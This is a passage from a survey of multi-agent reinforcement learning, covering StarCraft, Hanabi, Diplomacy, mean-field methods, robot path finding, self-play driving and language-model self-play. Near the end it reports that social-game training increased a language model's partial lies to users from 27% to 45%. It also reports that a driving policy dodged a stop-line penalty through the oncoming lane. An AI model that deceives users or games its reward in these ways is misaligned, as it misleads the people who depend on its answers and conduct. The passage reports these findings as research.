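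MACA's highest win rates are 79% with five agents and 76% with ten, both for the Protoss race. Two papers from 2026 report lower top scores. *MAGIC* reaches 66.5% with five Protoss agents, and the best method in *GRASP* reaches 56% with ten. These scores are hard to compare across papers because results for the same baseline vary widely. In the battle of 6 zealots against 24 zerglings, MAPPO had a median evaluation win rate of 100% in tests by Yu and colleagues but won only 55% of games in *MAGIC*. A large lead over MAPPO in a single paper is therefore weak evidence of progress.

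*SPECTra* (2025) plots learning curves for teams of twenty but reports no win rates. It finds that difficulty grows with team size when agents aren't told which attacks are currently possible. Geng and colleagues point out that the field has few benchmarks designed to test scaling. SMAC has at most 27 agents, while some methods target hundreds.

The choice of benchmark also affects which ideas look useful. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the payoffs in SMAC and SMACv2 as nearly monotonic, so methods that overcome QMIX's monotonicity restriction have little to gain there. Methods with equal final scores can also differ in how many samples they need. In *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that practised in a learned model of the game won an average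 of 61% of SMAC games with small step budgets (50,000 steps on the easier maps), compared with 21% for QMIX and 17% for MAPPO.

SMAC is slow to run because StarCraft II uses the CPU. *JaxMARL* (2023) replaces StarCraft II with a simplified battle simulator that runs on GPUs. It also corrects SMAC's reward, which gives too much credit for doing damage. On the map with 27 marines, a team that acts at random collects about half the maximum reward this way.

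### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

In all these battles, agents trained and played with the same teammates. Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own, is a better test of what happens when partners change. Players may tell each other only the colour or number of certain cards, and the number of hints is limited. Good teams therefore give hints extra meaning, so a hint about red cards might also mean "play your oldest card".

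Agents trained by self-play learn such conventions easily. In the two-player game, Yu and colleagues report average scores of 23.9 out of 25 for MAPPO and 24.0 for independent PPO. With five players, MAPPO scored 23.0 and independent PPO 20.8, so sharing information during training again helped more in the larger team. These scores, like those of Ataraxos, come from partners that trained together.

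Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) paired agents from separate training runs in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They trained the agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then one of the strongest methods for the game. Two-player teams averaged about 24 points in self-play, but about 2.5 when the agents came from different runs. The runs used the same code and differed mainly in their random seeds. Each run had converged on a good set of conventions, but the sets were incompatible, as when players follow different equilibria of the coordination game.

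A smaller game from the same paper shows why more training doesn't help. Two players each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, since that gives the highest reward with a partner who makes the same choice. Two players from separate runs then match one time in nine and average 0.11, whereas they would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

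Other-play trains agents to find that lever. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game without changing its rules, such as swapping the names of Hanabi's colours. During training, each agent's partner plays a randomly relabelled version of the game, so a convention that gives red a special meaning stops working. Together with an extra task in which agents predict their own cards, this raised the average score to about 22 when agents from separate training runs played together. The new agents averaged about 16 points with human partners, compared with about 9 for the original ones.

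Other-play removes only the conventions that break a known symmetry. Off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed in 2021, goes further by having an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed, simple policy. This policy is random at first, so a hint conveys only its literal information. The agent then learns the best way to play from that point on, and its new policy is used to interpret past moves in the next round. After four rounds, agents from separate runs scored about 23.8 together, almost the same as their 24.1 in self-play.

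That nearly closes the gap between runs of one method. A partner from another run is the easiest kind of unfamiliar partner because both sides were trained the same way. Other-play scored much lower with human partners than with partners from other runs.

### Diplomacy among seven players

Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. An attack usually needs support from another unit, often one that belongs to a rival, so a player without help from others tends to lose. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

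In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without human data. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in one turn, so DORA's policy network proposes a short list of candidates. DORA then searches for better candidates to add, using a method based on double oracle, and computes an approximate equilibrium among the candidates.

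DORA surpassed strong human players in a zero-sum, two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the full seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with an agent that used the same kind of training but started from a policy learned from human games. A single DORA among six copies of the human-based agent scored less than an equal share of one seventh, or about 14%, and so did a single human-based agent among six DORAs.

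Each agent did badly when it played alone against six copies of the other, so neither was simply the weaker player. This is strong evidence that the seven-player game has several stable ways of playing that don't work well together. More self-play would have made DORA better at playing with copies of itself, but nothing in its training steered it towards the way people play.

The remedy was to keep self-play close to human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained agents to maximise

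expected reward − λ × distance from a policy that imitates human players

This is the penalty from magnetic mirror descent, with human play as the reference policy. Here it also selects one equilibrium among many, in addition to damping cycles. A large λ gives human-like but weaker play, while a small λ gives stronger play that may drift from human conventions. The agents therefore modeled the other players as having varied λ values and used a small λ themselves.

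Two of these agents, both named Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants ranging from beginners to experts. The two agents finished first and third in the ratings. Cicero, a later program from the same research group, used a similar method in the full game with written negotiation. It placed in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game in an online league.

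## Methods for very large populations

The largest StarCraft teams in the benchmark tests had 27 agents, but a warehouse can hold thousands of robots. At that size no program can list the joint actions, so researchers use simplified models of how agents affect each other. The mean-field approximation assumes that an agent responds only to the overall distribution of the others, while local methods assume that an agent needs to know only about its neighbours. Many of the largest experiments also train a single policy and give every agent a copy.

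### One agent and the crowd

A mean-field game describes a population of identical agents, each too small to affect the whole. Cui (2024), in *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean Field Games*, sets out a version with a fixed number of steps. Write μₜ(x) for the share of the population in state x at step t. A representative agent in state xₜ takes action uₜ, earns r(xₜ, uₜ, μₜ) and moves to state x′ with probability p(x′ | xₜ, uₜ, μₜ). It looks for the policy π that maximises

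expected sum over t of r(xₜ, uₜ, μₜ)

If μ is given for every step, this is an ordinary single-agent problem. But μ depends on what everyone does. When the whole population follows π, it moves according to

μₜ₊₁(x′) = sum over x and u of [ μₜ(x) × πₜ(u | x) × p(x′ | x, u, μₜ) ]

An equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) in which π is a best response to μ, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows π. The simplest way to look for such a fixed point is a loop:

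1. Guess μ for every step.
2. Hold μ fixed and find the best policy for one agent, with reinforcement learning if the problem is too large to solve exactly.
3. Work out the new μ that results when the whole population follows this policy.
4. Go back to the second step with the new μ, and stop when μ no longer changes.

This loop does not depend on the number of agents, so it takes no more computation for a million agents than for a thousand. This is how the method avoids the curse of multiagency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes exploitability as the usual check on convergence. Here, exploitability is the most that one agent could gain by deviating from π while all the others follow it.

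Mean-field control is the cooperative version, in which a planner picks one policy for everybody to maximise the average reward. Its solution can differ from the equilibrium. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes s hours when a share s of the drivers uses it. In equilibrium, everyone takes the second road because it is never slower, and the trip takes an hour. A planner would send half the drivers each way, for an average of 45 minutes. The planner doesn't have to find a fixed point, but has to solve a problem whose state is the whole distribution μ.

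### Where the error of 1/√N comes from

Suppose each of N agents goes left with probability ½. In the mean-field model, exactly half go left. The actual share has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), which is 5 percentage points for N = 100 and 0.5 points for N = 10,000.

If rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the population distribution μ, the mean-field prediction of an agent's total reward in the N-agent game is off by at most c/√N, where c doesn't depend on N. This bound holds whether the agent follows the equilibrium policy or deviates from it. Since no deviation gains anything in the mean-field model, an agent can gain at most 2c/√N by deviating in the N-agent game.

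The constant c can be large. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove a bound of order H³/√N for games of H steps, provided that disturbances in the distribution don't grow from step to step. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so no agent can gain more than H. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if N is above H⁴, or 10,000 agents for a ten-step game.

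Disturbances that grow are a much bigger problem. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with two sides in which any imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps. In the model, the equilibrium policy keeps half the population on each side. With 10,000 real agents, a typical starting split puts 50.5% on one side, which grows to about 52.5%, then 62.5%, then 100%. With 100 agents, it grows from 55% to 75% to 100%, so having a hundred times as many agents delays the collapse by only two steps. They prove that the possible gain from deviating stays proportional to the number of steps H unless the number of agents is at least of order 2ᴴ, which is about a trillion for 40 steps.

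Games with no final step have a similar problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-case error falls no faster than N^(−0.0145), so a hundredfold increase in the number of agents might reduce it by only 6%.

Sudden jumps in the rewards are even worse. Cui gives the example of a majority vote between two options. If everyone votes at random, the model predicts a tie, but a real population, however large, nearly always produces a winner.

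These are all worst-case results. If the way agents move doesn't depend on where the others are, disturbances can't grow, and the 2ᴴ result doesn't apply. Assuming this independence is reasonable for shoppers choosing between stores, but not for cars in a traffic jam.

### When the loop converges

Cui shows how the learning loop can fail in a simple game. Every agent goes left or right and loses an amount equal to the share of agents that chose the same side. In equilibrium, half go each way. Suppose the first guess is that 60% go left. Going right is then better, so every agent goes right. Going left is then better, so every agent goes left, and the loop alternates forever.

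Many convergence proofs assume that the loop is a contraction, meaning that any two guesses lead to new distributions that are closer together than the guesses were. Cui proves that, in games with finitely many states and actions, a loop that picks its best responses from a finite set, such as the deterministic policies, is a contraction only if every guess leads to the same distribution.

Regularisation can restore it. Let each agent go left with probability

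1 / (1 + exp[(2s − 1)/η])

where s is the guessed share on the left and η, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. With η = 1, a guess of 60% leads to 45%, 52.5%, 48.8% and so on towards 50%. With η = 0.25 it leads to 31%, 82% and 7%, and the loop ends up swinging between about 2% and 98%. In this game it converges whenever η is above ½. Cui's general theorem guarantees it only above 1, so the proof asks for more randomness than the game needs.

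High temperatures make the loop converge but usually move the result away from the true equilibrium, the same trade-off as with a fixed penalty in two-player games. The left-right game is an exception because its equilibrium happens to be uniform. In an epidemic game, Cui's best average exploitability with a uniform reference policy was about 0.28. Repeatedly making the latest solution the new reference, much as R-NaD does, lowered it to about 0.07. In a larger taxi game, no temperature Cui tried gave both convergence and good play.

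Convergence can also be proved using monotonicity, which roughly means that agents receive lower rewards where it is more crowded. If the agents' movements also don't depend on μ, fictitious play and mirror descent approach the equilibrium, at a rate of 1/t in continuous time. The left-right game meets both conditions, and averaging its alternating guesses does give 50%.

Yardim and colleagues prove that, without such conditions, finding a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if the agents' movements don't depend on the population distribution μ and the rewards are linear in μ. Treating the population as infinite removes the difficulty that comes from the number of agents, but finding an equilibrium can still be as hard as in an ordinary two-player game.

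### Neighbours in a network

For traffic lights or power stations, the state of the nearest neighbours often matters more than the average over the whole system. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) studies networks in which an agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its direct neighbours. Let Qᵢ be agent i's expected discounted reward, given everyone's current states and actions. The decay condition is that changing the states and actions of all agents more than κ links away from i changes Qᵢ by at most

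c × ρ^(κ+1), with ρ below 1

Discounting alone guarantees this condition. Influence travels one link per step, so an agent κ + 1 links away can't affect agent i's rewards for κ + 1 steps. If rewards are at most r̄ per step and the discount factor is γ, the discounted sum of agent i's rewards from then on is at most γ^(κ+1) × r̄/(1 − γ). The condition therefore holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ).

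Each agent can then estimate its value from its neighbourhood alone. The paper's algorithm provably reaches a point where the gradient of the team's objective is of order ρ^(κ+1), but that point may be a poor local optimum.

The required neighbourhood can be large. With γ = 0.9, reducing ρ^(κ+1) to 1% takes κ = 43, which for agents in a row makes a neighbourhood of 87 agents. If each has two states and two actions, a table of their combinations has about 2 × 10⁵² entries. The method becomes practical when influence fades faster than discounting alone implies, as it does in systems where the starting state soon stops mattering. With ρ = 0.45, κ = 5 is enough, and the table for 11 agents has about 4 million entries. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020), which allows the links to change at random, lists this growth in memory as an open problem and suggests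 function approximation as a way around it.

Decay is no longer guaranteed without discounting. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves that it still holds for a large class of networks and also finds it in many randomly generated ones.

### Path finding with 10,000 robots

With parameter sharing, which MAPPO usually uses, all agents use one network, so its size doesn't depend on the number of agents. A shared policy can also control more agents than it was trained with. A natural test of this is path finding, in which robots on a grid must reach their goals without colliding and get a new goal each time they arrive.

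*PRIMAL2* (2020), an early learned method, had its agents imitate a central planner because some useful behaviours were hard to learn from rewards alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) used no demonstrations. Its reward was the total number of goals the robots reached in each step, and it trained on small maps with at most 140 robots.

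Choe's policy works in three stages:

1. A small convolutional network, with about 40,000 parameters, processes the map and current traffic once per step and scores the possible moves at every cell.
2. Each robot combines these scores with the shortest routes to its own goal, looking four steps ahead.
3. An allocation stage lowers the probability of moves into cells that several robots want.

The table shows results with 10,000 robots on maps the policy had not trained on. Throughput is the number of goals reached per step. WPPL and LLLG are planning programs, and SILLM-DG learned by imitating a planner.

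| Map | Choe's policy | Time per step | Best rival | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42.3 | 8 ms | WPPL, 42.8 | 1,809 ms |
| Sorting centre | 44.2 | 8 ms | WPPL, 44.3 | 1,315 ms |
| Berlin streets | 33.0 | 9 ms | SILLM-DG, 30.0 | 300 ms |
| Paris streets | 33.2 | 9 ms | SILLM-DG, 30.9 | 311 ms |
| Random, 10% obstacles | 54.2 | 6 ms | LLLG, 54.8 | 1,869 ms |
| Random, 20% obstacles | 47.5 | 7 ms | LLLG, 45.9 | 1,883 ms |

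The speed advantage looks smaller against a faster version of SILLM, which reached 42.3 goals per step in 13 ms in the warehouse. However, that version did much worse on the city maps. It was also trained for the specific map, while Choe used one policy for warehouses and sorting centres and another for everything else.

The allocation stage matters most where space is tight. With 12,000 robots and 20% obstacles, a policy retrained without it reached 27.9 goals per step instead of 54.5, but with 10% obstacles its throughput was only 2.4% lower. Throughput drops abruptly when the map gets extremely crowded. Choe suspects that long chains of robots then compete for the same cells, and that the allocation stage can't resolve these conflicts in the time it has.

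The network and the allocation stage both use information about the whole map, so the system is closer to a central controller than to 10,000 independent learners. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) instead has robots exchange messages with those nearby. It reports tests with up to 5,000 robots at 0.65 seconds per step. Two earlier communication methods were too slow to run at that size.

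### Battles, model economies and real cars

Training directly with a hundred agents or more is rarer. *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) does so in a grid battle between two teams of up to 100 agents. All agents on the learning team share one policy, which chooses moves and decides whether to send a message and to whom. Every ten steps during training, the program sorts the agents into loose groups and encourages messages within a group. It evaluates a message by comparing the recipient's predicted value with and without that message, an idea taken from the counterfactual baselines used for credit assignment in small teams.

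With 100 agents on each side, SCoUT won all its test battles and eliminated 99% of the enemy on average. ExpoComm, an earlier communication method, won 96% of its battles but eliminated 75% of the enemy on average. Independent Q-learning won none. In a pursuit game with 100 hunters and 40 targets, SCoUT caught 88% of the targets and ExpoComm caught 69%. SCoUT caught 41% without the groups and 58% without the message comparison.

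The baselines leave some doubt about what these results mean. ExpoComm lost every battle with 20 agents a side but won nearly all the larger ones, which suggests a problem with tuning. More importantly, Vora and colleagues didn't compare SCoUT with independent PPO or MAPPO, the simple methods that did so well in StarCraft. SCoUT uses PPO, so part of its lead over Q-learning may come from PPO rather than from communication.

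Memory can itself limit team size. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a strong method for cooperative tasks, uses an attention mechanism that needs too much memory for very large teams to be practical. In *Sable*, Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a mechanism whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and ran it with more than a thousand. Mahjoub and colleagues report that with 512 agents it processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as the transformer. It also had the best score on 34 of 45 tasks, but those mostly tested performance at moderate team sizes.

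*Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains 10 to 500 agents that earn, save and consume in a model economy. In the version meant to approximate a mean-field model, all agents start out identical. Each agent gets 100,000 updates, so the run with 500 agents takes 50 million steps. A mean-field loop would keep this total from growing with the number of agents, but would introduce an approximation error.

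The largest test on a real road involved little multi-agent learning. In November 2022, researchers drove 100 cars with learned cruise controllers on the I-24 highway in Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves (*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, 2024). Jang, Lee and Bayen (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the work as scaling up single-agent algorithms. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such controllers in a one-lane simulation that replayed recorded traffic. In that simulation, with 4% of the vehicles automated, fuel use fell by more than 15% on recordings with many waves.

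### Many copies or many different agents

Most of these experiments involve one agent copied many times. Choe's robots share a network, and so do the fighters in SCoUT. A market or a city contains people and firms with different aims and abilities, and these experiments don't show that hundreds of different learners can train together successfully. Geng and colleagues argue that the difficulty of a large team depends on how diverse the agents are and how much they rely on each other, as well as on their number. By that standard, seven Diplomacy players may well be a harder problem than 10,000 robots that mainly need to avoid each other.

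The objection is less serious for interchangeable agents. Agents that share a policy still behave differently if they have different goals or observations. Cui also cites a proof that giving every agent the same policy barely reduces performance in large cooperative populations of identical agents. A warehouse operator with many identical robots can therefore run one policy on all of them with little loss in performance.

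One way to handle a mixed population is to divide it into types, each with its own policy and distribution. This works well with a few large types. If 10,000 agents fall into 100 equal types, each type has only 100 members, and the typical error in the left-right split rises from 0.5 percentage points for the whole population to 5 for each type. The average over the whole population stays predictable, so the larger error matters only if an agent's outcome depends on particular types. But the program must also solve 100 linked learning problems instead of one. Cui also extends the theory to agents on a graph, where an agent's position determines which others it affects, and agents in similar positions can share a policy.

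Types don't help when one agent, such as a central bank or a dominant firm, is large enough to affect everyone. Cui's models treat a few such "major" agents individually and the remaining "minor" agents as a crowd. The crowd reacts to the major agents' moves, which may be random, so its path can no longer be predicted in advance, and the minor agents' policies have to take the major agents' current state into account. Each major agent also has to anticipate how the crowd will respond, so adding more major agents gradually brings back the many-player game that the approximation was meant to avoid.

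## Self-play in driving, robotics and language models

Board games suit self-play because a computer can simulate their rules exactly and with almost no computation. A driving or robot simulator only approximates the real world, so a program trained in it can also learn the simulator's errors. Text games have exact rules, but a language model has to write a whole passage for every move. A step of simulated driving takes even less computation than a move in Stratego, while a language model's step takes hundreds of thousands of times more.

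### A trillion steps of driving

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple without human driving data. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, and each world has up to 150 road users. A single network with six million weights controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. These road users travel to random destinations on eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total.

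Driving is a general-sum game because a crash hurts both drivers, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply. GIGAFLOW gets varied behaviour from reward weights rather than from a pool of older opponents. Each agent has its own weights for things like avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights, and it sees only its own. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic, so each has to cope with neighbours it can't predict.

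Training uses PPO with advantage filtering, which Ataraxos later used for Stratego. Here the filter drops up to 80% of steps, mostly uneventful driving. A full run covers more than a trillion steps, equal to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the reported rate of under $5 per million km, a run costs at most $8,000, about the same as Ataraxos.

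Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. CARLA has routes of 1–3 km with staged incidents, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded traffic. The policy beat the best earlier program on each, even though those programs were specialists. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged only five of the collisions avoidable. In many of the others, the car was already touching something when the scene began, or simulated traffic swerved into it. The researchers were assessing their own system, but they published videos of every incident.

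The policy also averaged 3 million km between incidents in a long test inside GIGAFLOW. Every other road user in the test was the same policy with its reward weights set for safety, so this figure resembles a Hanabi score among partners that trained together. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they drive on real roads among other people, so the comparison doesn't show that the policy is safer.

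Some skills appeared only late in training. In a test where three streams of traffic had to merge without lights, all agents succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps. Ordinary short scenes need far less training. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), agents trained for a billion steps on recorded Waymo scenes reached their goals 99.8% of the time in unseen scenes from the same dataset, and collided 0.4% of the time.

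### What the simulator leaves out

In GIGAFLOW, the policy receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, with some noise, because the simulator has no cameras or other sensors. The simulator detects collisions but doesn't model what happens after them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about real roads until such policies have moved from simulation to real vehicles.

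Errors in the simulator also limit how reliable a policy can become. Once crashes were very rare, software bugs caused most of the rest. Some cars "left the road" through gaps of under a millimetre between neighbouring lanes in the map files. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their failures and fixed the bugs. The $8,000 excludes all this work, which belongs to the development factor in the cost formula.

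In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies similar to GIGAFLOW's on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using an open-source simulator and one B200 GPU for 8–10 days per policy. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their networks were about a tenth of the size, were trained on 57 and 630 years of driving instead of 9,500, and had not been trained on CARLA's maps, so the test doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the lower scores.

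Their better-documented failures came from mismatches between the simulator and the test. They reviewed 110 red-light violations by one policy. About 84% occurred because CARLA penalises a car that is still entering the junction when the light changes, whereas their simulator penalised only touching the stop line during a red light. In the rest, the policy had learned to avoid the stop line, which covered only its own lane, by driving around it through the oncoming lane.

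Randomising the simulator can make a policy depend less on the simulator's details. Sisask and colleagues varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% without telling the policy. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently.

A more accurate simulator wouldn't by itself make the policy drive like a person. *SPACeR* (2025) names the lack of human-like driving as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that only maximises its reward may be unpredictable to human drivers. DORA had the same problem in seven-player Diplomacy, and *SPACeR* proposes a similar remedy, adding a reward for driving like a model trained on human data.

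### Learning from camera views

A real car has to work out from its sensors where everything is. Photorealistic images are too slow to render for billions of steps, so *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) draws the world as simple boxes and lines. Its renderer is about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, and allows training at 50,000 steps a second on one GPU.

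They still found that reinforcement learning took too much compute for a large vision network, so they first trained a small network that received exact positions, using 25 billion steps of self-play. The vision network then controlled all the cars and learned to imitate what the small network would have done in the same situations. In a test with a lighter vision network, imitation needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach a given score. This comparison excludes the small network's 25 billion steps, which took little compute.

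After further training to handle real camera images, the large network scored 38.5 in HUGSIM, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. The gain is modest, but the method needed no recordings of human steering decisions.

In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision network directly by self-play, without a teacher, for 50 billion steps, using four simple images of 96 by 54 pixels per step. In its own simulator, the network had about 40% more collisions than a network given exact positions. It also had six times as many red-light violations, perhaps because a distant light covers only a few pixels. On road layouts from the Waymo data, however, it reached 86% of its goals, compared with 72% for the other network.

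The vision network also slowed down before blind corners. The network given exact positions reacted to cars hidden from any camera, and Yin and colleagues expect a student network that imitates such a teacher to learn the same reactions. Their images contain only coloured shapes, so the work has yet to be extended to real cameras.

### Soccer robots

Real robots can't practise faster than real time and may break when they fall, so their self-play also takes place mostly in simulation. In *Science Robotics* in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Tuomas Haarnoja described small humanoid robots that play one-on-one soccer. The team first trained separate skills in simulation, such as getting up and scoring, and then trained a combined policy against earlier copies of itself. Random pushes and changes to the physics kept the policy from relying on exact details of the simulator.

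The policy then worked on real robots without further training. It walked 181% faster than a hand-written controller, turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up. These figures measure movement, not skill at soccer. The robots relied on motion capture to locate the players and the ball, so this experiment largely avoided the perception problem too.

Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a company announcement from September, describes a humanoid robot that learned soccer in 140 simulated years of play against recent versions of itself. According to the company, scoring was the only objective, and dribbling, tackling and shielding the ball emerged from it. The announcement gives no match results, training hardware or costs, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works.

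### Language models that play themselves

Self-play with a language model usually works like this:

1. A program describes the current state of the game in text and tells the model which player it is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move.
3. The program carries out the move and gives the new state to the other player, which is the same model with different instructions.
4. At the end, training makes the winner's replies more likely and the loser's less likely.

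Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. They wanted to know whether the games would improve reasoning in general, rather than to reach champion-level play, so they tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

A game's two roles often have different chances of winning, which adds noise to the learning signal. The method therefore keeps a running average of results for each role in each game and subtracts that average from each new result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.3, a win counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without these averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

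With them, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Models that had already received further training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model already trained for reasoning rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

Much of the large gain may come from learning to use abilities the base model already had. Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model, with no self-play, raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 39.7%, which is more than half the improvement. Self-play on three-card Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%. The trained model also wasn't especially strong at the games it trained on. It won only 33% of negotiation games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while an instruction-tuned model without this training won 46%.

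Self-play improved reasoning more than training against fixed opponents did. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than it did with self-play. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model learning to exploit one opponent's habits.

### Social games against a fixed opponent

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (November 2026), He, Li and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about self-play. They used games such as Werewolves, in which four to six players talk, vote and try to find out who belongs to a hidden team. They trained Qwen3-4B on three games and held out three others for testing.

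The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models, then learned from wins and losses. In the second stage, it played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, played the other side. The program played each starting deal eight times and scaled the results within that group. A win counted about 2.6 if the other seven attempts lost, but only 0.4 if six of them also won.

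The table shows win rates. In the tests, the trained model controlled its whole team.

| Opponent and games | Before training | After imitation | After 180 updates from wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, trained games | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Gemma-3-27B, held-out games | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained games | – | 46% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, held-out games | – | 32% | 38% |

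The 81% was therefore measured against the model's own training opponent. The second stage added 24 points against that opponent, Gemma, but only 11 against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. The difference was greatest in the hidden roles, which require deception. In those roles, the win rate rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8. The model had learned, in part, how to beat one particular opponent, as had the attackers trained against KataGo.

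The gain on held-out games is also less certain than it looks in the table. He and colleagues chose the 180-update version because it did best on those games. Its performance fell from 54% to 45% after 60 more updates, and a repeat of the whole run ended at 38% after 180 updates. Ten lighter runs averaged 46%, so about six points over imitation is a better estimate of the gain.

The researchers also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. After 40 updates, it won 69% of the trained games against Gemma, which it had not played during training. This was as good a start as the main method's. Near update 90, training broke down, and the model's replies ran on until they hit the length limit. Restarting didn't help. None of the 12 runs with one trained seat collapsed.

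This doesn't necessarily contradict *SPIRAL*, which used two-player games, a different training rule and a different measure of success. Both studies found that language-model self-play can collapse, into empty reasoning in one case and endless text in the other. They don't establish when a fixed opponent is the better choice.

Training on these games also affected honesty outside them. In test conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news, outright lies fell from 47% after imitation to 31% after 240 updates, but partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful replies didn't change significantly.

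### The cost of one step

The following estimates use the researchers' own cost where they give one, and otherwise a price of $2.60 per H100-hour, derived from the Ataraxos bill. Estimates for a real robot are based on an assumed 50 decisions a second and a guess of $10 an hour for power, repairs and supervision.

| Setting | Basis | Cost per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego, Ataraxos | $8,000 for 208 billion moves | $0.04 |
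| Driving, GIGAFLOW | $8,000 for a trillion steps | $0.008 |
| Driving from simple images, *Pictura* | 1.3 million steps a second on 32 H100s | $0.02 |
| Real robot | $10 for 180,000 steps | $56 |
| Language model, *SPIRAL* | 200 H100-hours for 51,200 samples | $10,000 |

The last row assumes that one sample is one turn. If a sample is a whole game of about five turns, the cost is $2,000. Either way, a language model's step costs at least 50,000 times as much as a Stratego move and 250,000 times as much as a step in GIGAFLOW.

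Most of the difference comes from the size of the network and the length of its replies. A reply in *SPIRAL* has about 1,400 characters, or roughly 350 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). Each token uses all four billion weights, so a turn takes about 1.4 trillion weight uses. GIGAFLOW's network has six million weights and runs once per step, so a step takes about 230,000 times less work, ignoring the parts that run separately for each nearby object.

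The *SPIRAL* run cost only about $520, far less than GIGAFLOW's, because it used about 20 million times fewer steps. Earlier training had already taught the model to read rules and reason about them, which replaced most of the exploration, as training on human games did for AlphaStar. The $520 doesn't include the cost of the model's earlier training.

Time limits training on real robots more than money does. At 50 decisions a second, one robot would need more than 600 years to take a trillion steps. Even Skild AI's 140 years of soccer would take 100 robots over 16 months of continuous play, so the quality of the simulator matters a great deal in robotics.
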